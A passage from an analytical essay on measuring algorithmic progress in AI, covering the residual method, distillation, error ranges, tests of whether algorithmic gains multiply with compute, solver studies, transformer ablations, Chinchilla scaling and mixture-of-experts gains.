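Someone who sees only models trained with 10²⁵ operations would measure a tenfold gain in both cases. But if compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the second innovation becomes worth 4.5^0.25, or 1.46, times as much each year. The residual method would record this as 46% annual progress in algorithms even if nobody had invented anything since. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) suggest that much of the measured progress before 2023 came from earlier innovations becoming more valuable as compute grew.

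To distinguish the two cases, researchers need models trained with very different amounts of compute from each of two periods. Public data don't provide this because frontier developers train at similar scales and scale up together. Ho and colleagues did measure how fast capability rose among models with roughly equal compute. If the line were steepening, these rates should be higher at larger scales. They ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year with no clear pattern, and each was based on 3 to 10 models.

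The Llama families don't help much either. If newer algorithms made the line steeper, k should rise from one generation to the next, but it went from 0.18 to 0.20 and then down to 0.12. With four models in each family, these changes could easily be noise.

### What else ends up in the residual

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can make algorithms look more efficient than they are, because the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the ability of the larger BERT model and took 3% as much compute to train. By the usual accounting, that is an efficiency gain of about 33 times. But DistilBERT could not exist without BERT, and training both took 103% of the compute used for BERT alone.

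Ho and colleagues exclude models they know to be distilled, but developers often don't disclose distillation. When they put those models back, the central estimate fell from about 6 to about 5, so distillation doesn't seem to explain most of the estimate. Undisclosed distillation could still affect both figures.

Post-training, the stages after a model has learned to predict text, causes a similar problem. It now includes training a model to reason at length, and developers publish little about how much compute they use for this. Ho estimates that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on some science and maths benchmarks. The residual already includes at least part of that gain, so a forecaster who starts with a residual of 6 or 10 and then adds a multiplier for reasoning counts that part twice. Adding a multiplier for better data causes the same double counting.

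Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, takes this criticism further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He divides the gains into several groups and argues that only one consists of better learning algorithms in the usual sense. He estimates that this group has contributed less than a tenfold gain since 2018, excluding the transformer and a correction to how developers balance model size against data. That is about 30% a year, far below the threefold or fourfold annual gains that people usually quote.

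Byrnes tests his account on nanochat, a small open-source project that matches GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs about $73, while GPT-2 cost around $43,000 in 2019. He suggests that the roughly 600-fold reduction might break down as

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (tuning for the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

Byrnes offers these numbers as a plausible split, not a measurement. Swapping the algorithm and data factors would give the same total, as would many other combinations. But the example shows that a 600-fold fall in cost is compatible with only a fivefold gain from learning algorithms, or about 26% a year over seven years.

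Byrnes also thinks that figures from inside AI companies may count some gains twice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes imagines a company whose training runs use 60% of its chips' peak speed. It buys more chips, and problems with communication between them reduce the share to 40%. Engineers then bring it back to 60%, which the company could call a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. If the company had doubled its chips, multiplying the two gains would suggest a threefold increase in useful computation, but the actual increase would be twofold.

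In another of his examples, a new chip can calculate with shorter, less precise numbers, and engineers adapt the training software to use them, which cuts costs by a factor of 1.3. Whether anyone counts this gain twice depends on how they measure hardware. Epoch AI's figure for performance per dollar multiplies operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits, so it leaves out the gain from using shorter numbers. A measure that counts only operations would include the gain in hardware, and a forecaster who also included it in algorithms would count it twice.

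Readers raised several good objections to Byrnes's post. One pointed out that Amodei was describing the current rate, which may be higher than in the past because companies now employ more researchers. Byrnes changed his wording but still doubted that progress had sped up much. Another reader listed 15 techniques in recent Chinese models that the experiments behind Byrnes's estimate didn't cover, including a training method called Muon, which the reader estimated gives about a twofold gain by itself. One of the researchers who ran the experiments replied that they were meant to explain progress only up to mid-2023. Byrnes's tenfold estimate includes a guessed allowance for newer techniques.

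The same reader compared three families of models that used neither distillation nor data chosen to resemble the benchmark. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used about a tenth of the compute to reach the same score on a common-sense test as two open model families from 2023. The reader saw this as evidence that large algorithmic gains exist. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books, so its advantage could come from data. There isn't enough public information to tell which of them is right. The comparison also undermines the assumption that developers have equally good methods at a given date, since the older model was more efficient.

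Some replies question whether data and algorithms are separate. For example, tasks for teaching a model to reason and the training method that uses them are each useless without the other. Any split of the credit between them is therefore partly a convention, which is a reason to measure both together as software progress, as Ho does.

### Multiplying the ranges

A simple error calculation shows how these uncertainties combine. Epoch AI divides growth in training compute since 2018 into faster chips, more chips and longer training runs, and gives the 10th and 90th percentiles for each. Ho's personal guess for algorithms also has an 80% range.

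| Factor | Central value per year | 80% range | Multiply or divide by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip speed | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | 1.04 |
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | 1.13 |
| Length of training run | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | 1.12 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 10 | 2–50 | 5 |

The last column is the square root of the ratio of the upper limit to the lower limit. For algorithms, √(50 / 2) = 5, so the range runs from a fifth of the central value to five times the central value.

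The first three central values multiply to 3.65. Multiplying all the lower limits together, and then all the upper limits, would give 2.8 to 4.8, but this exaggerates the uncertainty because the three estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction at once. If the errors are independent, we can take the natural logarithm of each number in the last column, square the logarithms, add them and take the square root. For the three physical factors this gives

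√(0.042² + 0.121² + 0.111²) = 0.169

and e^0.169 is 1.18. Growth in compute is therefore 3.65, multiplied or divided by 1.18, or about 3.1 to 4.3 times a year. When Epoch AI estimates the growth in compute directly, it gets 4.17. The two differ because many models lack data on one or more of the factors.

Including algorithms raises the central value to 36 and the logarithm of the error to

√(0.169² + 1.609²) = 1.618

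which is a factor of about 5. The 80% range for growth in effective compute is then 7 to 184 times a year. If the true rate is uncertain but constant, the range after three years is roughly 400 to 6 million. Knowing the three physical factors exactly would hardly help, because algorithms account for about 99% of the squared error.

We could not detect an interaction in a range this wide. If compute and algorithms reinforced each other with an interaction factor I of 1.2, the central value would rise from 36 to 44. Even an I of 2 would raise it to 73, still well inside the range.

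A more precise estimate of the residual wouldn't solve the problem. The residual method converts the rise in capability into growth in effective compute, then divides by the growth in physical compute to get the efficiency gain. With the average k from Ho and colleagues, the rise of 0.55 units represents a 26-fold increase in effective compute, and dividing by 4.5 gives an efficiency gain of 5.9. Multiplying the two factors always gives back the total, because the method calculated one of them from that total.

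Any interaction therefore ends up in the figure for algorithms. Suppose that new algorithms would have tripled efficiency if compute had stayed the same, and that growth in compute roughly doubled this gain. The residual would be about 6. It would also be about 6 if the algorithms multiplied efficiency by 6 at every scale, with no interaction. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to train models with both the old and new algorithms at several scales.

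## Testing whether better algorithms and more compute multiply

A basic test of whether better algorithms and more compute multiply needs an old algorithm and a new one, each run with the same two amounts of compute, one small and one large. Suppose the new algorithm with 10²⁰ operations does as well as the old one with 3 × 10²⁰, so its compute-equivalent gain is 3. If the new algorithm with 10²² operations does as well as the old one with 3 × 10²², the gain is still 3, and the two routes multiply over that range. If the old algorithm needs 6 × 10²² operations to match it, the gain has doubled. In that case, a forecaster who multiplied the gain measured at the smaller scale by the growth in compute would get half the true combined gain.

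Developers have rarely run an old algorithm with a lot of compute, because they drop it once they have a better one. Researchers therefore have to go back and train the old algorithm with that much compute. They also have to tune both algorithms equally well at every scale, or poor tuning will look like a poor algorithm.

### Old software on new computers

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran this experiment in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. SAT solvers are programs that look for true and false values that make a logical formula true. The researchers tested three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, running each on a 1999 desktop computer and on a server they bought in 2019, with a limit of 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number of problems solved.

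| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

Fichte's team compared the contributions of hardware and software and found them about equal, with a slight advantage for software. The two also seem to reinforce each other on each of three measures. The new computer let the old solvers solve 27 more problems and the new solvers 97 more. It multiplied the odds of solving a problem by 1.9 for the old solvers and by 24 for the new ones, and it cut the number of unsolved problems by 19% for the old solvers and 92% for the new ones.

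Even so, speed-ups that multiply exactly could produce this table. Suppose an old solver on an old computer needs 100 hours for a problem, and new hardware and new software each make it 20 times faster. Either one alone cuts the time to 5 hours, which is still over the limit, but together they cut it to 15 minutes. A benchmark with many problems like this would show a large jump when both changes arrive, even though neither made the other more effective.

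Two of the solvers swapped rank between the old computer and the new one, and no change of scale can remove that reversal. On the old computer, MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition, solved 77 problems, 29 fewer than Glucose, a solver from 2016. On the new one, MapleSat19 solved 195 and Glucose 188. MapleSat19 also solved 4 more problems than Grasp, from 1996, on the old computer and 119 more on the new one. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation for MapleSat19's weak result on the old computer, but suspected that its developers had tuned it heavily for modern hardware. The new computer also had much larger caches (fast memory close to the processor), so this comparison changed more than the number of operations.

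*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) measured speed directly in a neighbouring field. Mathematical-programming solvers search for the best plan under a list of constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. In a linear program the quantities can take any value, while in a mixed-integer program some must be whole numbers. The paper estimated that hardware became about 20 times faster over the two decades. Better algorithms made solvers about 9 times faster on linear programs and 50 times faster on mixed-integer ones, for total speed-ups of about 180 and 1,000 times.

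The total of 1,000 isn't evidence that the two routes multiply, because it would equal 20 × 50 whether or not they interact. The factor of 20 compares the old software on the old and new computers, and the factor of 50 compares the old and new software on the new computer. When one change follows the other, the total gain is always the product of the two gains. Testing whether the routes multiply would also require running the new software on the old computer, which Koch and colleagues couldn't do because current solvers don't come in versions for the old 32-bit machines.

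They do report signs of interaction in both directions. In an earlier study that they summarise, one commercial solver became 12 times faster on average between 1997 and 2002, but 528 times faster on problems that had taken the old version more than 27 hours. Some of that difference arises because choosing problems by the old solver's time picks out those on which it did unusually badly. Their own tests included 240 mixed-integer problems, of which 149 were too hard for any old solver to finish within a day, even on a modern computer. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on those 149.

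These programs split a problem into branches and search them for the best solution. The interaction is negative because newer algorithms mostly reduce the number of branches, whereas newer chips mostly gain speed by searching many branches at once. A solver that needs only one branch gains nothing from the extra parallelism. Koch's team concluded that the two kinds of progress used to support each other but now do so only partly. Graphics chips could change that again. None of the leading solvers used them in 2020, but the 2026 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes their growing use for linear programs.

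### The test for language models

For language models, researchers can replace the four results with two fitted curves. Training loss tends to fall as a power of compute, so if we ignore the floor that no model can get below,

old algorithm: loss = a₁ × C^(−α₁)

new algorithm: loss = a₂ × C^(−α₂)

Here C is the number of training operations, and a larger exponent α means that loss falls faster as compute grows. To find the compute-equivalent gain of the new algorithm at C, we look for the amount C′ that gives the old algorithm the same loss:

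a₁ × C′^(−α₁) = a₂ × C^(−α₂)

Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives

gain = C′ / C = (a₁ / a₂)^(1/α₁) × C^(α₂/α₁ − 1)

The first factor is a fixed number, and the second depends on compute unless the exponents are equal. If they are equal, the gains from the new algorithm and from more compute multiply. If the new algorithm has the larger exponent, its gain grows with scale, and if it has the smaller one, its gain shrinks. The ratio α₂/α₁ is also the elasticity of effective compute with respect to physical compute.

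| α₂ / α₁ | Change in the gain per tenfold increase in compute | Change over five tenfold increases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.89× | 0.56× |
| 1 | None | None |
| 1.1 | 1.26× | 3.2× |
| 1.39 | 2.5× | About 90× |

A ratio of 1.1 is easy to miss. Over one tenfold increase in compute, researchers have to distinguish a gain of, say, 2.5 from a gain of 2, and slightly better tuning of one model could produce the same difference. Testing over a wider range of compute helps, but the exponents still have to be very accurate. For exponents near 0.09, an error of 0.001 in each changes the predicted gain after five tenfold increases in compute by about 20%.

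Researchers also have to subtract the floor before they fit the curves. If they leave it in, the curves flatten at large scale for a reason unrelated to either algorithm.

### Taking a modern model apart

Gundlach and colleagues applied this test in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to explain an earlier estimate by Ho's team that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They first ran ablations, experiments in which they replaced one modern component with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed. The test model was tiny by current standards, with 3.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

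| Modern component | Older version | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer, which keeps the network's internal values in a stable range | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the parameters during training | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of each word's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
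| Cosine schedule for the size of training steps | Other common schedules | Less than 1.05× |

These efficiency gains don't multiply together. The team built a "Retro" transformer with older versions of four components: the normalisation, position encoding, inner function and step schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. For the whole change from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times. Both results imply an interaction factor (the measured gain divided by the predicted gain) of about 0.37.

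The size of that shortfall depends on the method. The 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted across many model sizes. When the team used individual training runs instead, the gains were 2.7 and 5.9, so the interaction factor was 0.76 for the four components and 0.27 for the whole change. With either method, multiplying the separate gains overstates the total, but we can't tell by how much.

Removing one component from a modern model may exaggerate that component's value. Gundlach's team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would do worse than it did in a Model T because the parts around it don't fit. This is an interaction between algorithms, though, so it isn't evidence of how algorithms interact with compute.

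To test that, they trained LSTMs and both kinds of transformer at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. They searched for the best step size for each architecture at 11 model sizes and fitted a rule for the sizes in between. When they followed published advice for LSTMs and used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, one LSTM's loss was 6.5, against 5.9 without it. Given their loss floor of 1.9 and their LSTM exponent of 0.067, closing that gap would take about (4.6 / 4.0)^(1/0.067), or 8 times as much compute. One outdated setting could therefore have created an apparent gain as large as the 7.9-fold gain they measured for the whole change of architecture.

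| Model | Exponent α | α relative to the LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 1 |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | 1.33 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 1.39 |

On these curves, the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM is 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4. The transformer needs about 27 times as much compute to reach the lower loss as the higher one. This is clear evidence that the gain from this change of architecture doesn't simply multiply with compute, at least at small scale. The gains of 6.3 and 26 that Epoch AI cites for the same change probably come from an earlier version of these experiments, so they aren't independent confirmation.

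The modern and Retro transformers have similar exponents, and Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the improvements made since 2017 give about the same gain at every scale. That is reasonable for the range they tested, but the ratio of the exponents is 1.045, which would double the gain over a ten-million-fold increase in compute. Small experiments can't rule out an interaction of that size. The team also measured scaling only for the four components as a group, so growth in one component's gain could hide a decline in another's.

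### From small runs to frontier models

The second scale-dependent change is a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach's team calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following the older rule. They assumed the Chinchilla formula for loss was correct and didn't train models to compare the two rules.

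By their formula, the two rules are almost equally good at 10¹⁹ operations. The newer rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations, and by 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²², the scale they use for 2023. The older rule worked in the range where its inventors had tested it, but wasted more compute as developers moved beyond that range. Nobody knows how many developers followed the older rule, so the calculated saving may not have happened in practice.

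The team then extended all its results to the 2023 scale.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² operations | Share of the logarithm of the total | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% | Curves extended from small training runs |
| New rule for model size and text | 3.7× | 16% | Calculation from the Chinchilla formula |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% | Small training runs and other papers |

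The gains multiply to a total of about 3,360-fold. Because they multiply, we measure their shares using logarithms, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The last row includes a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. The total is still short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, which better data, other inventions or errors in the exponents might explain.

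Most of the 3,360-fold gain is extrapolated. The team found two gains at small scale for the whole change from an LSTM to a modern transformer, and the larger was 29-fold, about two-fifths of the total on a log scale. The largest transformer in the experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, by the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, and the 2023 scale is 65,000 times larger.

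Small errors in the exponents have large effects over that distance. If the LSTM's true exponent were 0.070 instead of 0.067, five tenfold increases in compute would multiply the transformer's gain by 44 instead of 87. When the team made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller and 25% larger, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case. The total is therefore very uncertain, but the finding that most of it depends on scale is more robust, provided the curves stay straight.

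The statistical errors are tiny, at most 0.001 on each exponent, but they measure only how well the line fits the small runs. The bigger uncertainty is whether the exponents hold beyond those runs. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published little on how to scale LSTMs, so a better recipe might narrow the gap. Earlier studies also disagree: two found little difference in exponents between architectures or optimizers, while one on speech found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs did.

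The extrapolation can be partly checked at the scale of 2017, when the transformer appeared. Extending the curves to that scale gives a gain of about 77. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates a gain of 20 to 50 from the results in the original transformer paper. The best earlier English-to-French translation system used 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, and a transformer matched or beat it with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a gain of at least 23. A larger transformer, with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, did about as well as a group of older models that used 1.2 × 10²¹, a gain of 52. These systems differed in more than architecture, so this is not a controlled test. But the larger transformer took about a hundred times as much compute to train as the largest one in the experiments, and the gain was roughly as large as the extrapolation predicts. There is no similar check at the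 2023 scale, because nobody trains LSTMs that large.

Sanderson and colleagues also ran their own experiments with nanoGPT, a small open-source language model, at two sizes. Improvements they classed as independent of compute gave a combined gain of up to 3.5 at both sizes. Improvements they classed as compute-dependent made the smaller model worse and brought the larger one about level with the baseline. The direction fits the theory, but the compute-dependent improvements only stopped doing harm at the larger size and did not produce a large gain. The classification also rests partly on where an improvement is most useful in practice. For example, they counted sparse attention as compute-dependent because it helps most with very long texts, which take a lot of compute to process.

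The two teams disagree about the gain from mixture-of-experts models. Gundlach's team assumes a constant gain of 2, while Sanderson's puts it at about 7 and classes it as compute-dependent. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 article from a research organisation that studies advanced AI, cites two scaling studies that support Sanderson's view. One estimates a gain of 7 at 10²² operations and the other a gain of 20 at 10²⁰, and in both the gain keeps growing with compute. If the gain does grow this way, even the 12% that the decomposition assigns to "everything else" depends partly on scale.

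### Gains that fade

The formula also covers improvements that become less valuable as compute grows. Suppose a new training method doubles efficiency in a small experiment but has an exponent ratio of 0.95. With 100,000 times as much compute, the gain falls to a factor of 1.12. After another tenfold increase the gain is gone, and beyond that the old method is better. Developers usually try ideas on small models first, so their early results will overstate the value of such a method.

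Data filtering may be an example of an improvement that helps less as compute grows. According to Forethought, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* claims that removing low-quality text helps models trained with little compute, but that with enough compute it is best to filter nothing. One possible reason is that a small model can absorb only part of the available text, so it benefits from careful selection, while a large one can learn something even from poor text.

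The evidence on optimizers, the rules that adjust a model's parameters during training, doesn't show the same decline. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of several sizes with AdamW and with SGD and found almost the same scaling exponents, so AdamW's advantage, a factor of about 1.67, stayed about the same over the range they tested. But SGD was unstable, its curve bent slightly at small scale, and they found SGD nearly impossible to scale when the model processed more than 128 examples at a time. A 2025 study they cite found only a very small gap between the two optimizers once SGD had the right settings. A new optimizer's advantage can therefore shrink because researchers learn to tune the old one, even if scale has no effect. If they tune the old one well only on large models, the results will look the same as if the advantage faded with scale.

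Someone with only a small-scale result can't know whether to adjust it up or down for larger scales. A small-scale result would greatly underestimate the transformer's gain and greatly overestimate that of a method whose advantage fades. Testing at two sizes still leaves a lot of room for error. If a method looked twice as efficient at 10¹⁸ operations and 1.8 times as efficient at 10¹⁹, and its gain kept shrinking at that rate, its advantage would disappear after about seven tenfold increases in compute. But if the true gain at 10¹⁹ were 2.1, the same extrapolation would show the advantage growing.

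### Would progress stop if compute did?

If most past gains came from algorithms that become more valuable with scale, algorithmic progress might depend on growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM rises 63% a year, but they stay twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer throughout. The 63% annual rise would stop if compute stopped growing.

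Forethought estimates the size of the effect using slightly different figures for the same experiments. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025. If every training run had been held at 10¹⁸ operations, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of that 155-fold gain comes from the transformer. Without an invention of that size, progress at fixed compute would have been much slower still.

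Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of the argument. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute, and suppose that

capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, even to 1,000, adds nothing until T grows too. In such a world, automating AI research would produce better algorithms that nobody had the compute to use.

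But they also suggest that the expectation of more compute every year may have led researchers to algorithms that work best at large scale. A developer whose next training run will be four times larger has good reason to look for methods that work well at that size, but little reason to look for methods that need a million times more compute. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a stronger reason to look for improvements at the scale they already had. On this view, past gains depended on scale partly because of what researchers chose to look for, so that dependence doesn't show that they would find little at a fixed scale.

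The drop in the time needed to train a model that matches GPT-2 provides some evidence for the reply. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to reach a fixed loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the change of architecture explains none of this drop. Based on work by Gundlach's team, the same paper reports that efficiency improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Seven years at the small-scale rate would give a 17-fold improvement. The GPT-2 figure is about 40 times larger than that and close to what the frontier rate would give over the same period.

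Some of this gap comes from what each figure measures. Training time also falls when software makes better use of chips, even if the number of operations stays the same. The ablations didn't cover training data or inventions after 2023. Data may account for much of the fall, since Byrnes's rough split of a similar drop in cost gives data a larger factor than learning algorithms. GPT-2 also had 1.5 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the largest model in the scaling experiments. The record still shows that people can find large gains when they keep the target fixed, but not whether compute and algorithms multiply, because nobody has measured how much the same set of improvements would help a frontier model.

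It also doesn't show that progress would be unaffected by a halt in compute. The people who sped up GPT-2 training could borrow ideas that others had found with much larger budgets. Forethought argues that more compute also makes good algorithms easier to recognise. In 2026 even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by perhaps a hundredfold, which researchers would be unlikely to miss. At a small enough scale, the transformer would have looked like a minor improvement or none at all.

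Forethought also points out that scale dependence makes the past a poorer guide in either direction. If each new level of compute opens up a different set of possible algorithms, the set available at 10³² operations might be much richer than today's. Someone who accepts that past progress needed growing compute could therefore become more confident that plenty would be left to discover if compute stopped growing at a very high level. This is coherent, but no measurements support it, whereas the slower rate at fixed compute is at least based on experiments.

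The disagreement affects policy. Forethought argues that a cap on the size of training runs would hold back AI for longer than forecasts based on steady algorithmic gains suggest. It also argues that suppressing new algorithms while compute keeps growing would probably fail, because those algorithms would become too obvious to miss. Sanderson and colleagues emphasise the gains still available with little compute and conclude that restrictions on hardware can slow progress but not stop it. The two positions are compatible and differ mainly over how much researchers can achieve at fixed compute.

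A developer could measure this. It could give one research group a fixed number of operations for each training run, keep the data and test text the same, and let the group improve the algorithms for several years. Efficiency would rise 3.4-fold in three years at 1.5-fold a year, and almost 16-fold at 2.5-fold a year. Most errors in tuning and measurement would be too small to hide that difference. To test the reply about incentives properly, the developer would also have to limit the group's access to new ideas from larger runs.

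## Testing data, architecture, reinforcement learning and computation at answer time

Researchers can test other pairs of routes the same way they test algorithms and compute. They have a well-established formula for model size and data, two large experiments on groups of AI agents that suggest different conclusions, and very little evidence on reasoning at answer time.

### Data and model size

A developer with a larger compute budget can train a larger model, or train the same model on more text. The Chinchilla study fitted a formula that separates the two effects:

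loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. The first number is the floor, the second term is a penalty for a small model, and the third is a penalty for little data. The table applies the formula to a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, and then to several ways of scaling it up.

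| Change | Compute | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 0.354 | 0.536 | 2.580 |
| 10× the parameters | 10× | 0.162 | 0.536 | 2.388 |
| 10× the data | 10× | 0.354 | 0.281 | 2.325 |
| 100× the parameters | 100× | 0.074 | 0.536 | 2.300 |
| 100× the data | 100× | 0.354 | 0.148 | 2.192 |
| 10× of each | 100× | 0.162 | 0.281 | 2.133 |

Increasing model size and training data tenfold each lowers the loss more than increasing either one a hundredfold, although all three options use the same amount of compute. Even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 2.226 if it were trained on only 20 billion tokens, because a larger model doesn't reduce the part of the loss caused by limited data.

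On the loss scale the two gains add exactly, since the formula has no term that contains both N and D. Converted into equivalent amounts of data, they more than multiply. The original model would need 4.9 times as much data to match a model with 10 times the parameters. To match a model with 10 times the parameters and 10 times the data, it would need about 600 times as much data by the formula. If the gains only multiplied, it would need 4.9 × 10 = 49 times as much, so the interaction factor is about 12. If parameters and data both grew a hundredfold, no amount of data would let the original model catch up.

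Model size and data therefore strengthen each other, but a forecaster shouldn't add this effect on top of the usual compute trend, because developers already increase both together. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula of the same form to their own training runs. By their estimate, the best use of 10²⁰ operations is a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 9.7 billion tokens. With 10²² operations, it is 18.8 billion parameters and 88.6 billion tokens, roughly ten times as many of each. The interaction matters for a forecast mainly if either model size or data stops growing, and data is more likely to stop.

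### When good text runs short

A data filter multiplies with compute only if it saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. But filtering also discards text, which can force larger training runs to repeat what remains. Suppose a developer has a trillion tokens of web text and keeps the best tenth. A training run of 50 billion tokens can use only good text without repeating any, while a run of 10 trillion tokens would have to go through the filtered text 100 times.

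*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) found that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as new text, and that further passes eventually add nothing. In this example, the filter would start losing its advantage at around 400 billion tokens. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) found the same problem in models that learn from images with captions. A small, high-quality dataset quickly lost value when repeated, and developers with more compute did better if they also used some lower-quality data.

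Both results suggest that strict filtering helps less as compute grows, in line with *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. But the cause here is a shortage of text, so a developer that could produce unlimited good text, for instance by having models write it, would not face the same trade-off.

Other methods become useful only when compute is plentiful and text is scarce. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) looked for the best results a developer could get from a fixed set of 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. The standard recipe, which trains larger models on repeated data, eventually led them to memorise the text. The researchers prevented this with much stronger weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small, and then averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that with unlimited compute this recipe would match the standard one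 with about a fifth of the data.

A developer with more text than it has the compute to train on has little use for such methods. They become more valuable as compute outgrows the supply of text. But 200 million tokens is about 1/180,000 of Qwen3's training text, and the prediction that the saving will persist at larger scales is an extrapolation.

### Mixture-of-experts models and compute

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers consist of separate sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them, so the model can have far more parameters for the same computation per token. Gundlach's team assumed that this gives a constant twofold gain, in which case the gain would multiply with compute.

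Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, tested how the gain changes with scale. They trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters, after first working out good training settings for each architecture. They then compared how much compute a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model needed to reach the same loss. For a design that uses 3.1% of its experts for each token, their fitted formula gives these gains:

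| Training operations | Gain over a dense model |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2.9× |
| 10²⁰ | 4.6× |
| 10²² | 7.2× |

Each tenfold increase in compute makes the gain about 1.26 times larger, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.1 in the exponent test for algorithms.

Most of the experiments used between 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ operations, so the last row is an extrapolation. To check it, Tian and colleagues trained a large mixture-of-experts model and a large dense model on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model had 17.5 billion parameters but used only 0.85 billion for each token, while the dense model had 6.1 billion. The mixture-of-experts model used less than a seventh of the compute and finished with a slightly lower loss and slightly better benchmark scores. One comparison can confirm the size of the gain near that scale, but not how fast the gain will grow beyond it.

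An earlier study had found the opposite trend, with the benefit of experts shrinking as models grew. Ludziejewski and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier study's use of the same amount of text to train every model. The benefit does shrink as the model gets larger if the dataset is fixed, but it grows with the dataset if the model size is fixed. When a developer increases both in the best proportions, the compute saving grows.

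The gain from a mixture-of-experts architecture depends on data as well as compute. At 10²⁰ operations, a model with 32 experts does best with 24.9 billion tokens, 2.6 times as many as a dense model. At 10²² operations, it needs 1.5 times as many. A developer that is running out of text may therefore gain less from this architecture than experiments with plentiful text suggest.

Memory also limits the gain, because a model has to store all its experts even though it uses only a few at a time. Ludziejewski and colleagues calculated the best number of experts for a model that has to run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The best number is 16 with 10²² training operations and 8 with 10²³, while at 10²⁴ an ordinary dense model is best. With eight such chips, 16 experts is still best at 10²⁴. Someone who tested the architecture only on a single chip would conclude that its advantage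 fades with compute.

The evidence favours a gain from mixture-of-experts that grows with compute, as long as data and memory grow too. Theory doesn't settle how long the gain can keep growing. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) discusses when adding experts mainly changes the constant in a scaling law rather than the exponent, which would make the gain the same at every scale. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) also points out that most experiments have kept the rest of the network fixed, so changing another part of the model could alter the result.

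### Ceilings and efficiency in reinforcement learning

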